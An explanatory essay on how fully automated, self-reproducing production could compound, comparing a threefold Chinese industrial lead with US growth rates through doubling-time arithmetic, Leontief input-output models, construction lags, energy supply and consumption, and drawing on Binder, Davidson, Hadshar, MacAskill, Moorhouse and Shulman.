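# Initial industrial stock versus growth rate when automated production compounds

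## What does it mean for automated production to compound?

Production compounds when an economy uses part of its output to expand its capacity to produce. For example, a steelworks supplies a maker of machine tools, and those tools equip a second steelworks, so steel output rises the following year. Every industrial economy does this to some extent, but slowly, because factories need workers and can't manufacture them. Several researchers now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics could remove that limit. Output might then double every year or so, rather than over decades as it does today. They call this an industrial explosion, meaning very fast physical growth that results when automated factories build more automated factories.

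Growth on that scale would change which countries are powerful, and countries would start with unequal industrial bases. China accounts for nearly 35% of the world's manufacturing output and the United States for around 12%, according to *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025), an assessment by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. People who have thought about it disagree on whether a threefold lead would settle a race between two automated economies or hardly matter, and much of their disagreement is about how compounding works.

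### Why labour sets the pace today

In a workshop with twenty lathes and ten machinists, about ten lathes stand idle at any given moment. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made the same point about whole economies in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the work people do.) Shulman said each extra machine is worth less as factories multiply and the number of workers per factory falls. The human population grows by about 1% a year, according to the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, so the supply of workers grows slowly.

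A textbook formula shows roughly how large the effect is. Economists often write output as K^0.25 × L^0.75, where K is capital, L is labour, and the exponents match the share of income that each one earns. The 0.25 for capital comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), who give that share for the period since the Industrial Revolution in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If the number of machines doubles while the number of workers stays fixed, output rises by about 19%. With 32 times as many machines, output is only about 2.4 times its original level. The formula is crude, but MacAskill and Moorhouse draw a similar conclusion from history, that accumulating capital explains only a minor part of modern income growth and better ways of using it explain more.

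In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that we consume about four-fifths of what we produce and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital, so little is left to add to the stock of capital. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Coefficient Giving, attributes this to the fact that more factories would be no use without workers to staff them, rather than to a lack of thrift.

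### What changes when factories can build workers

Production is fully automated when machines can do every task it requires, so human labour no longer limits it. Producers can then add workers by manufacturing them. Binder gives the example of a robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour. It saves $5,040 a week and pays for itself in six weeks. The robot's price is a guess about mass production, but not a wild one, since Unitree, a Chinese firm, already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500.

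Such an economy would take longer than six weeks to double, because the robot also needs a factory to work in, and the factory needs steel, chips and electricity, all of which take much longer to expand. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar stress this in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They doubt that any single robot will ever copy itself. They expect an array of machines, spread over many factories, to make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the array as a whole can reproduce. MacAskill and Moorhouse list what the array would have to do, from extracting materials to building power plants and producing the chips that control the robots. Once labour is no longer a constraint, growth is limited by how fast the whole array can reproduce.

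In the formula above, L now grows along with K. If both double, output doubles, and 32 times the machines (with their robot operators) produce 32 times the output instead of 2.4 times. This requires no inventions beyond those that made the automation possible. Binder expects economists to find this strange, because standard theory holds that an advanced economy needs new ideas to keep growing. But Binder points out that this theory assumes workers can't be manufactured.

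According to Binder, production could compound for a while even if automation were incomplete. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the remaining one. This assumes that the displaced workers can do the remaining task, which seems a safe assumption for loading trucks but less so for maintaining chip-making equipment.

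A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's technical series on the same subject, also raised the question of demand, asking who would be buying a car every other day. Another reader replied that the owners of the machines might want them for other purposes, such as an arms race. The first reader objected that arms races are a rather special case. I think the objection has some force for ordinary consumer economies, but two states racing each other for industrial power are that special case.

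### Stock, growth rate and doubling time

A country's initial industrial stock, S, is the factories, machines, power plants and other physical capital it has when automated growth begins. The growth rate, g, is the proportional increase in stock or output per year, compounded continuously. The doubling time, T, is how long stock or output takes to double, and it equals ln(2)/g, or about 0.693/g. After t years, the country's stock is S × 2^(t/T).

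Continuously compounded growth rates are smaller than the annual percentages reported in the news. An economy that doubles in one year has grown by 100%, but its continuous growth rate, g, is 0.693, because capacity added in January helps build more in February.

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, a g of about 0.023, as Davidson notes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The table shows how one unit of stock grows over five doublings, at that pace and at a doubling time of one year.

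| Doublings | Stock | Added in the latest period | Years elapsed if T = 30 | Years elapsed if T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 60 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 120 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 150 | 5 |

Each doubling time adds as much stock as existed when it began. After five doublings, half of the stock is less than one doubling time old, and the original stock makes up about 3% of the total.

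An economy doubles more slowly when some of its output feeds and houses people instead of building more productive capital. The share of output that goes into building capital is the reinvestment share. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a toy case in which automated factories can build a full set of copies of themselves in two years, but only three-quarters of the factories work on copies. The stock of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, so it doubles in about two and a half years instead of two.

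### Why count machines and not dollars

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up what an economy produces at market prices, which works fairly well when relative prices change slowly. Suppose an economy makes 100 machines and 900 haircuts a year, each sold for a dollar. Automation then raises machine output tenfold and cuts the price of a machine to ten cents, while the number and price of haircuts stay the same. At the old prices, output has grown by 90%, from 1,000 to 1,900. At the new prices, it has grown by about 10%, from 910 to 1,000. A general who saw only these growth figures would not learn that the country now makes ten times as many machines.

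MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that agriculture shrank to less than 1% of American GDP because productivity rose enormously while people's appetite for food was limited. America still grows a lot of food. Binder expects an industrial explosion to change prices so much that he doesn't try to convert his results into GDP. He argues that military power depends on how much gets built, not on what it sells for. In Shulman's example, a country could, after enough growth, field thousands of interceptors for every missile its rival owns.

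Physical output is also hard to total, because tonnes of steel cannot be added to numbers of chips. If every industry doubles together, any one of them can serve as the measure, but a comparison between two countries depends on what is counted. China's manufacturing output is about three times that of the United States. It installed about nine times as many new industrial robots in 2025 (354,000 against nearly 38,500), according to industry figures that 李 (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency in *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场*. Neither manufacturing output nor robot installations are a direct count of industrial stock.

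### What a head start is supposed to buy

Some argue that the country with the most factories begins far ahead and stays there. Tobin (2025) told a US congressional commission that manufacturing is China's key strategic advantage and gives it leverage as AI transforms physical industry. *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, a report by the industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, argues that once robots build robots, each unit lowers the cost and improves the quality of the next, and other countries will find it extraordinarily hard to compete. Casado and Neuberger (2025), in *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also see China "running away with the hard power part of AI".

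The opposing camp thinks that when production compounds quickly, any fixed multiple of initial industrial stock is worth only a short head start. Binder observes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. A country with four times the factories therefore loses its whole advantage if it starts two years late. A commenter on the copy of Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* at the online forum LessWrong concluded that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else, provided it had a lead of years, or perhaps months, in AI development and faced no attack or severe trade embargo from the rest of the world.

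The two camps can agree on the arithmetic. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between them never changes. In Davidson's example, an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size. Faster doubling does shorten the time the smaller country needs to reach the larger one's present size, which is about 1.6 doubling times for a threefold lead. A large initial stock is therefore very valuable to a country that starts on time and grows as fast as its rival, but much less valuable to one that starts late or grows more slowly.

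SemiAnalysis also makes a claim about growth rates. If a bigger base makes each robot cheaper, the leader not only starts with more stock but also grows faster, so the ratio of its stock to its rivals' increases. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a different reason for unequal growth, which is that authoritarian countries might reinvest more of their output or ignore environmental rules, and so pull ahead of democracies.

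### The condition behind all of it

The argument depends on full automation of production, which has not happened. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments of humanoid robots quadrupled in 2026, but most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release from the International Federation of Robotics, puts the working stock at 5 million in 2025, up 9% from the year before. At that rate it would take about eight years to double. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots for a net gain of roughly 400,000, so around a third of the new ones replaced old ones.

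Some individual plants have gone much further. SemiAnalysis describes a Xiaomi factory that makes a smartphone every second with no human employees. But it performs fixed tasks in a carefully arranged space, and it doesn't produce more factories. For output to compound without labour, the mines, foundries, power stations and building sites that factories depend on would also have to run without people.

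Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder reads this as an unstated prediction that full automation won't arrive, which may be right but is "a claim about technology rather than economics". That reading may not hold for all of them. Davidson reports that most economists expect no great acceleration even from AGI, so some may expect full automation and still doubt that it would greatly speed up growth.

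## How much time is a threefold head start worth?

A threefold lead in industrial stock is worth about 1.6 doubling times, which is how long the smaller stock takes to reach the larger one's starting size. That is 19 months if automated production doubles every year, and nearly eight years if it doubles every five years.

### Turning a ratio into a delay

Suppose China has three units of industrial stock and the United States has one. The head-start ratio, R, is one side's stock divided by the other's at the same date, so here R is 3. If the United States begins automated growth first and doubles its stock every year while China's stays constant, the United States has two units after 12 months and draws level with China after about 19. If China then begins automated growth and also doubles its stock every year, the two countries stay level.

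The time by which China started late is the start delay, d. Over that time the American stock grew by a factor of 2^(d/T), where T is the doubling time. Once both countries are growing, China's stock divided by America's is therefore:

R ÷ 2^(d/T)

A delay of one doubling time halves the late starter's ratio, and a delay of two doubling times cuts it to a quarter. The countries end up level if 2^(d/T) equals R. Solving for d gives the break-even delay:

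d = T × log2(R)

The base-2 logarithm of R is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to R. One doubling gives 2 and two give 4, so reaching 3 takes between one and two doublings, and log2(3) is 1.58. In terms of the growth rate g, the same formula is d = ln(R)/g, or 1.10/g for a threefold lead.

The table gives the break-even delay for a threefold lead at several doubling times. The last column shows what remains of the lead if the larger country starts one year late.

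| Doubling time | Break-even delay for R = 3 | Ratio left after a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6 months | 0.0007 |
| 6 months | 9.5 months | 0.75 |
| 1 year | 19 months | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 3.2 years | 2.1 |
| 5 years | 7.9 years | 2.6 |
| 25 years | 40 years | 2.9 |

With a 25-year doubling time, which is close to the present pace, a year's delay reduces the larger country's relative position by less than 3%. With a one-month doubling time, the same delay leaves it with less than a thousandth of its rival's stock. A one-month doubling time is extreme, but Davidson, writing for Forethought, finds it plausible that physical infrastructure could double in weeks at the limit of technology.

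Small changes in T can change which country ends up ahead. If production doubles every year, Binder's two-year head start is worth a factor of four, which more than cancels a threefold lead in initial stock. But Binder also calculates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months. Two years is then 1.2 doublings, a factor of 2.3, and the country that began with three times the stock is still ahead by about 30%.

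The formula leaves out the late country's growth while it waits, though any real country would keep growing. If it grows at today's pace, doubling every 30 years, the break-even delay is longer. The increase is only about 20 days if automated production doubles every year. With a five-year doubling time, the delay rises from 7.9 years to 9.5. With a 25-year doubling time, it rises from 40 years to roughly 240, because the early starter is then growing only slightly faster than the late country. The bottom row of the table is therefore a poor guide to any actual race, although its arithmetic is correct.

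The break-even delay only brings the early starter to parity. To turn a threefold deficit into a threefold lead, it needs a delay twice as long, or 38 months if stock doubles every year.

### A lead that is cheap to offset can still last

If output doubles every year in both countries, the larger country can start up to 19 months after the smaller one before it loses a threefold lead. If they start at the same time, it keeps that threefold lead for as long as both grow at the same rate.

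If both countries start on the same day, China has 3 × 2^(t/T) units after t years and the United States has 2^(t/T). The growth terms cancel, so the ratio stays at 3 as long as both grow at the same rate, whatever the value of T.

Meanwhile the absolute gap doubles every period, from two units at the start (3 against 1) to 64 after five doublings (96 against 32). If a unit is the capacity to build 1,000 missiles a year, the United States goes from 2,000 missiles a year short to 64,000 short, and faster growth makes this happen sooner.

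The confusion may arise because the 19 months also appear in this case, as a lag. The United States will have in 19 months what China has today. Davidson's comparison of the United States with a British economy one-eighth its size shows why a shorter lag can mislead. Eight is three doublings, so at the recent pace of one doubling every 30 years, Britain is 90 years behind. If both economies doubled every year, Britain would be only three years behind, but it would still be one-eighth the size, because America would have grown eightfold by the time Britain reached America's present size. An army facing eight times as many drones is helped little by being able to match the enemy's current stock in three years.

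A short doubling time makes it easier for an interruption to undo a lead. In the early 2000s the United States produced about a quarter of the world's manufacturing value added and China about 6%, according to ITIF's *New Study Finds US Share of Global Manufacturing Fall to 11 Percent* (2025), which draws on United Nations data. By 2024 that fourfold American lead had become a 1.6-fold Chinese lead. That swing equals about 2.7 doublings, and it took around two decades of much faster Chinese growth. If automated production doubled every year, a 33-month delay in starting would produce an equally large swing. A long dispute over permits, or a ban on imported chips, could conceivably delay a country that long.

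### How large is China's lead?

The threefold figure comes from the two countries' shares of world manufacturing output. Other measures give quite different ratios. The table shows each ratio as a number of doublings and as a break-even delay for an economy that doubles every year.

| Measure | China | United States | Ratio | Doublings | Break-even delay if T = 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added, 2024 | $4,661 billion | $2,913 billion | 1.6 | 0.7 | 8 months |
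| Electricity consumption, 2025 | 10,573 TWh | 4,536 TWh | 2.3 | 1.2 | 15 months |
| Share of world manufacturing output | nearly 35% | about 12% | 2.9 | 1.5 | 18 months |
| Industrial robots in use, 2024 | 2,027,000 | 393,700 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 28 months |
| Steel used, 2025 | 796 million tonnes | 91 million tonnes | 8.8 | 3.1 | 38 months |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 38 months |
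| Crude steel produced, 2025 | 961 million tonnes | 82 million tonnes | 11.7 | 3.6 | 43 months |
| New iron made from ore, 2025 | 837 million tonnes | 27 million tonnes | 31 | 5.0 | 60 months |

The smallest ratio is for value added, which is what factories sell minus what they buy from other firms. The dollar figures come from *Quanto vale a indústria de manufatura global?*, a compilation by the freight-software company Cargoson. They fit reasonably well with 2023 United Nations data in Voronoi's *China Is the World's Manufacturing Superpower*. In that data, China has 29% of the world total, almost 12 percentage points more than the United States, which is a ratio of about 1.7.

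The 35% and 12% are probably shares of gross output, which counts everything that factories sell, including sales to one another. Suppose one firm smelts steel, presses it into panels and sells $100 worth of cars. If it splits into three firms, the steelmaker might sell $40 of steel to the panel maker, which sells $70 of panels to the assembler, which sells the same $100 worth of cars. Gross output rises from $100 to $210, but value added is still $100 because the firms make no more cars than before. Gross output can therefore exaggerate the lead of a country whose factories buy a lot from each other.

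Value added includes profits on patented drugs and other products that don't help build factories. It also measures Chinese production in dollars at market exchange rates, so a machine that sells for less in China counts for less, even if it does the same work. For both reasons, value added probably understates China's lead in the capacity to build more industry.

Comparing electricity use avoids most of the problems with prices. Switchgear Magazine took its consumption figures from *Global Electricity Review 2026*, an annual survey by the energy think tank Ember. Neither country trades much of its power abroad, so the ratio for generation should be nearly the same. Energy Institute data in Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* also show China generating more than the United States, the European Union and India combined. China's lead is widening. Its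 consumption rose by 503 TWh in 2025, about a ninth of total US consumption. The ratio of 2.3 may still be too low for factories alone, because homes and offices use a larger share of electricity in the United States than in China.

### Steel and robots

Measured in steel, China's lead looks enormous, but its size depends on whether one counts steel produced or steel used. *World Steel in Figures 2026* (World Steel Association, 2026) puts China's crude steel production at nearly 12 times America's. Because China exports steel and the United States imports it, the ratio for steel use is smaller, at just under nine. Chinese use has fallen by about a sixth since 2021. If that has left some mills idle, production figures understate China's industrial stock, since those mills could restart.

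The ratio is far larger for iron made from ore. China's combined output of pig iron and direct-reduced iron, the two main forms, is about 31 times America's. American mills make 71% of their steel in electric furnaces, which mostly melt scrap, while Chinese mills make only 11% that way. This matters because scrap becomes scarce when production compounds. If steel output doubles every year and products last ten years, this year's scrap comes from a year when mills made about a thousandth as much steel. A country that relied on scrap would have to build a lot of smelting capacity, which China already has.

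The number of robots in use is a better measure of a country's starting stock than the number installed each year, which suggests how that stock will change. China had just over two million industrial robots in 2024, twice as many as three years earlier (International Federation of Robotics, *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots*, 2025). The United States had 393,700, only 3% more than the year before (Control Design, *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment*, 2025). If China kept installing nine times as many robots a year as the United States, and robots lasted equally long in both countries, its lead in robots in use would gradually rise from fivefold towards ninefold.

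Neither robot figure measures the whole economy, however. In Binder's calculations, the robots and chips that replace workers make up such a small part of output that even a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly affect the growth rate. Power plants, buildings and heavy machinery matter more.

Steel has a similar problem. A country with 12 times the steel and 2.3 times the electricity can't run an economy 12 times as large, because it would run short of power first. It could use the spare steel to build power plants, so the surplus would help, but by less than the full ratio. Electricity and robots in use seem to give the most sensible range for China's overall lead, from a little over two to about five, which includes the threefold lead. If production doubles every year, that range corresponds to a break-even delay of 15 to 28 months.

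China's lead in value added may have stopped growing quickly. Richard Baldwin's *Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?* reports that China's share of world manufacturing rose steeply from 1995 to 2015 and much more slowly since. Chinese manufacturing now grows at close to the world average. But the robot and electricity figures suggest that China's physical lead is still widening, so an estimate for an automated race in the 2030s should probably start from a higher ratio than today's.

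### Why a tenfold lead is only 3.3 doublings

A tenfold lead in initial stock would be overwhelming between two countries that start together and grow equally fast, but it offers surprisingly little protection against a late start. Stock grows tenfold in about three and a third doublings. With a doubling time of one year, that takes 40 months, so a country that starts 40 months late loses its tenfold lead.

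Each doubling adds more than the one before, so the early starter does most of its catching up at the end. For the same reason, a hundredfold lead equals only 6.6 doublings, and a thousandfold lead about ten.

Each extra factory adds less time to a head start than the one before. Suppose two countries each begin with one unit and have a one-year doubling time. If one of them builds two more units before the race starts, it gains a 19-month lead. Building another seven, to reach ten, adds only 21 months. An extra unit therefore helps the smaller side more. If China has three units and the United States has one, another unit is worth 12 months to the United States but only five to China.

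The same arithmetic applies to the LessWrong commenter's idea that a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a lead of years, or perhaps months. A nation with 1% of the world's industrial stock is 6.6 doublings behind the other 99%. If stock doubles every year, the nation needs a head start of more than six and a half years to match the rest of the world combined. To match it with a six-month head start, the nation would need a doubling time of less than four weeks. "Years" is therefore plausible if growth is fast, but "months" would require growth close to the fastest that anyone in this debate takes seriously.

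Errors in the head-start ratio matter less than errors in the doubling time, because the break-even delay is proportional to the doubling time but grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. If China's lead is threefold and production doubles every year, the delay is 19 months. A fivefold lead would raise it to 28 months, while a threefold lead with a five-year doubling time would raise it to 95.

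## How fast could a fully automated economy double?

With today's production methods, a fully automated economy could probably double every one to two years. The most careful estimate is 9 to 14 months for an economy that reinvests everything it makes, and 15 to 26 months for one whose people consume much of the output. At those speeds, an economy that starts three times as large as another is 14 months to almost three and a half years ahead.

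### Counting what industry buys from itself

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's technical series, bases that estimate on input-output tables. These record what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief projected America's 1950 steel needs to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the tables to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

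The latest full set of American tables covers 2017, because the survey behind them runs every five years and the tables take years to compile. Companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder removes the workers from 398 industries and calculates how fast the rest could reproduce itself if nobody consumed anything. This maximum growth rate is also called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

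### A worked example with two industries

Imagine an economy that makes only machinery and structures, where structures means factory buildings, power stations, roads and so on. Each industry needs a standing stock of both:

| To produce $1 million a year of | Machinery needed | Structures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | $1 million | $1 million |
| Structures | $0.25 million | $1 million |

Suppose the economy produces $100 million of machinery and $200 million of structures a year. This requires $150 million of machinery (100, plus a quarter of 200) and $300 million of structures (100 plus 200). A year's output of each is therefore two-thirds of its existing stock. Both stocks can grow at g = 0.667 per year, so the economy doubles every 12.5 months.

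Output depends heavily on the proportions of machinery and structures. If the same $450 million of capital consisted of $300 million of machinery and $150 million of structures, the shortage of structures would leave most of the machinery idle and limit output to $150 million a year, half of what the balanced economy makes.

The right proportions can be found by starting with any mix of outputs and repeatedly replacing it with the mix of capital it requires. Producing $1 million each of machinery and structures requires $1.25 million of machinery and $2 million of structures, a ratio of 1 to 1.6. Outputs in that ratio require capital in a ratio of 1 to 1.86, and the next rounds give 1.95 and 1.98, approaching 2. At a ratio of 1 to 2, the economy needs capital in the same proportions in which it produces it, and the stock of each good is 1.5 times its yearly output. This multiple is the largest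 eigenvalue of the table, and the growth rate is 1 divided by 1.5, or about 67% a year.

Real industries also wear out their capital and use up materials. If a tenth of capital wears out each year, growth falls from 0.667 to 0.567. If each industry also uses up a tenth of its own output, only nine-tenths remains for building and replacing capital, so growth falls to 0.9 ÷ 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the doubling time is nearly 17 months.

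For any number of industries, the balance is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists every industry's yearly output. Ax is the material that industries use up, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital that allows every industry to grow at rate g. B extends the small table above to all 398 industries. The equation leaves nothing for consumption or export. Rearranging it gives (I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = x/g, where I is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number 1). The largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)⁻¹B is therefore 1/g, which a computer can find using much the same method as in the two-industry example.

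### What the American tables give

Assuming free labour and present factory hours, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.61 a year, a doubling time of just under 14 months. He then adopts less generous assumptions step by step. Automated labour isn't free, so he adds two industries, one making robot bodies and one running data centres. He assumes that a $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time people and that a $425,000 computer server does the mental work of about 130. He also allows for more expensive mining and fuel, for the time it takes to build things, and finally for consumption.

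The table shows how each step lengthens the doubling time, with growth rates in brackets. "Emergency" means wartime-style staffing around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance. "Non-stop" means every plant runs all 168 hours of the week, which no real plant could quite do.

| Added at each step | Present hours | Emergency | Non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months (0.61) | 10 months (0.85) | 6 months (1.38) |
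| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months (0.56) | 11 months (0.79) | 7 months (1.26) |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 16 months (0.51) | 12 months (0.70) | 7 months (1.20) |
| Construction lags | 18 months (0.45) | 14 months (0.59) | 9 months (0.95) |
| People consume part of output | 36 months (0.23) | 26 months (0.32) | 15 months (0.57) |

Binder expects robot factories to fall between the last two columns, which gives the estimate of 9 to 14 months. Working hours matter more than robots, mines or construction. An American building site operates about 40 hours a week, so the same cranes and excavators could in principle do four times as much if they ran around the clock.

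A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would slow growth more than Binder's essay suggests. In the technical version, it cuts the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. The cost estimate could be off by a factor of ten, because plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. However, the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly.

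In these calculations, construction and machinery make up about 37% of the economy's output, compared with 6% in America today. A country would need several years to reach those proportions, so the rates above describe steady growth after that change, not the first doubling.

### Why construction time limits growth

Construction time matters more the faster an economy grows, because a factory uses up steel and machines but produces nothing until it opens. Waiting a year for a factory makes little difference when the economy grows at 3% a year. But if the economy doubles every year, a factory that opens today was built with materials from a year ago, when the economy was half the size.

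In the simplest version, an economy's stock can produce k times its own value each year, and every new piece of capital takes L years to start work. New capital arriving today comes from the output of L years ago, which was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate is therefore:

g = k × e^(−gL)

Since g appears on both sides of the equation, the delay reduces growth more when growth is faster, which partly offsets any increase in g. The table gives the solutions for three levels of productivity.

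| Time in which the stock produces its own value | Doubling time, no lag | 3-month lag | 1-year lag | 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 10 months | 12 months | 17 months | 22 months |
| 7.5 months | 5 months | 7 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 1.5 months | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months | 8 months |

Making capital ten times as productive cuts the doubling time to a tenth if there is no construction lag, but only from 17 months to five if the lag is one year. Anyone who predicts doublings in weeks therefore has to explain how factories and power stations could be built in days.

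At doubling times of around a year, though, lags have a limited effect on growth. In the full model, Binder assumes a lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. The lag is about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually until the plant opens. A six-month lag therefore allows a year to build a factory. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, so a year seems fair for a factory, though not for a nuclear power station. Even with lags of two years for structures (which means four-year projects) and six months for equipment, the emergency growth rate is 0.46 per year before the allowance for mining, a doubling time of 18 months.

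These lags cover construction but not permits. In a later part of the series, Binder gives each industry its own lag and assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay, which democracies have rarely managed outside wartime. If a plant that takes a year to build waits three years for approval, the delay may not tie up much capital, but it will still slow the country's expansion.

### Fuel and electricity

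More expensive metals would barely slow growth. Binder estimates that realistic declines in ore quality over the first few doublings would reduce the growth rate by about 0.02. If all mining needed twice as much capital, oil and gas, which use far more capital than metal mines, would account for about three-fifths of the slowdown.

Electrification has a bigger effect. Oil would run short after a few doublings, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate, so a fast-growing economy might have to run on electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants. Both need more capital for each unit of energy than the present mix. Binder replaced the whole energy supply with one technology at a time, at emergency hours and before construction lags:

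| Energy supply | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present fossil-based mix | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Solar without storage, 2030 costs | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months |

Solar panels alone do well on growth, but they produce nothing at night. Four hours of batteries wouldn't keep a steelworks running until morning, as a reader of the series pointed out and Binder agreed. A dependable solar grid would therefore slow growth further, unless batteries become much cheaper or factories shut down at night.

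The range of 9 to 14 months doesn't fully account for the slower growth of an all-electric economy. Binder doubles mining and fuel costs partly to cover a renewable grid, but this lowers the emergency rate only to 0.70, while the all-electric calculations give 0.45 to 0.50. With the same construction lags, the electric economies would grow at roughly 0.40 to 0.44, doubling in 19 to 21 months. That agrees with the remark in Binder that an electrified economy would double in closer to two years than one. A country willing to burn coal and gas would therefore grow significantly faster, at least for a few doublings.

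### How much people consume

Consumption lengthens the doubling time more than any other step in Binder's table. A standard formula for how much a society should save gives the growth rate as:

g = (maximum growth rate − ρ) ÷ η

Here ρ measures how strongly people prefer consumption now to consumption later, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as they get richer. When η is high, people see less reason to save for a future in which they'll be rich anyway. The results in *The AI Industrial Explosion* fit ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5. With these values, an economy running at emergency hours reinvests a little over half of its net output (what remains after replacing worn-out capital) and doubles every 26 months. Economists' estimates of η run from about 1 to 2, which would put the doubling time between 17 and 34 months.

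No formula can predict how much a country in an arms race would save. Binder expects governments and companies to reinvest most of their output because they fear falling behind each other, which is plausible for two hostile states. But voters who have just lost their jobs to robots may want a large share of what the robots make. If people consumed four-fifths of net output, close to the share of all output that Americans consume now, the doubling time would be about four to six years. Consumption would double in the same time, so few people would feel they were making a sacrifice.

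### Choosing methods that suit cheap labour

All these figures assume that robots take over factories designed for human workers paid American wages. In the third part of the series, Binder allows other production methods, still without new inventions, and puts the maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, which means a doubling time of 4 to 8 months if nothing is consumed. With the same savings formula as before, the doubling time would be about 7 to 14 months.

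The least speculative change is to stop building things that only human workers need, such as offices, canteens and driver's cabs. If each industry's construction lag is as short as Binder thinks AI could make it, this change alone raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 per year, which gives a doubling time of a little over nine months. A second change is to build cheaper capital that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a good investment when interest rates are 5%, but in an economy that doubles every year, it is a negligible part of the total stock for almost all of its working life.

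Binder also considers older production methods. Over the past seven decades, American manufacturers have mostly saved labour by using more machinery, so a steel mill of 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less capital for each tonne. If robots make labour cheap, the older design may be the better one to copy. If labour is treated as free, America's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. When Binder lets the economy pick the best method for each comparable product from five years, and adds the other changes, the maximum rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8.

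The faster half of this range deserves less confidence than the slower half. Comparing machinery from 1987 and 2017 requires adjusting its price for inflation, and the adjusted figures may not measure the same thing. Binder also took the limits on how much cheaper each type of capital could become from an AI model's engineering estimates, which were not based on measurements. Eight months looks fairly well supported as the shortest doubling time with better-chosen methods, but four months would require most of the guesses to turn out favorably.

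An engineer who commented on the series estimated an even shorter doubling time of about five weeks. The engineer started with a machine shop that could copy itself in around a year, and got most of the gain from making everything one-fifth the size, since many industrial processes run five times faster at that scale. The engineer acknowledged that ovens and electric motors are exceptions. A miniature economy would also eventually have to build full-sized power plants to produce full-sized goods.

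### Simpler estimates

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar answer in the Forethought note with a much shorter calculation. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar treat that as the doubling time, but it would be about 17 months if new capital immediately began producing more capital.

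They then adjust the figure because the simple ratio leaves out human labour, which accounts for roughly half the cost of producing capital. They expect running factories day and night to more than make up for this. Better management by AI might also shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Together, these adjustments give a doubling time of a year or less, though much of the gain comes from a guess about management. The ratio also covers only manufacturers' own capital, and the power companies that supply them need far more capital for each dollar of output.

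Davidson and Hadshar's second method starts with a robot's earnings. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would earn $240,000, and if it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But that $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost. If a factory lasts ten years, the price of each year's robots covers a tenth of its cost, while an economy that doubles every year must pay for a whole new factory within the year. Davidson and Hadshar think this raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and that removing the cost of human designers and managers could bring it back to about one. They trust this method less than the first. They also end their appendix by saying that early doublings would probably take "a few years", which is vaguer and slower than the roughly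 one year they use elsewhere.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of two and a half years comes from the toy case described earlier, which assumes, without testing, that factories can copy themselves in two years. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman expects doublings within months once AI and robots do essentially all the work. This is an informed judgement, not based on a model of every industry, and it agrees best with Binder's estimate for redesigned production.

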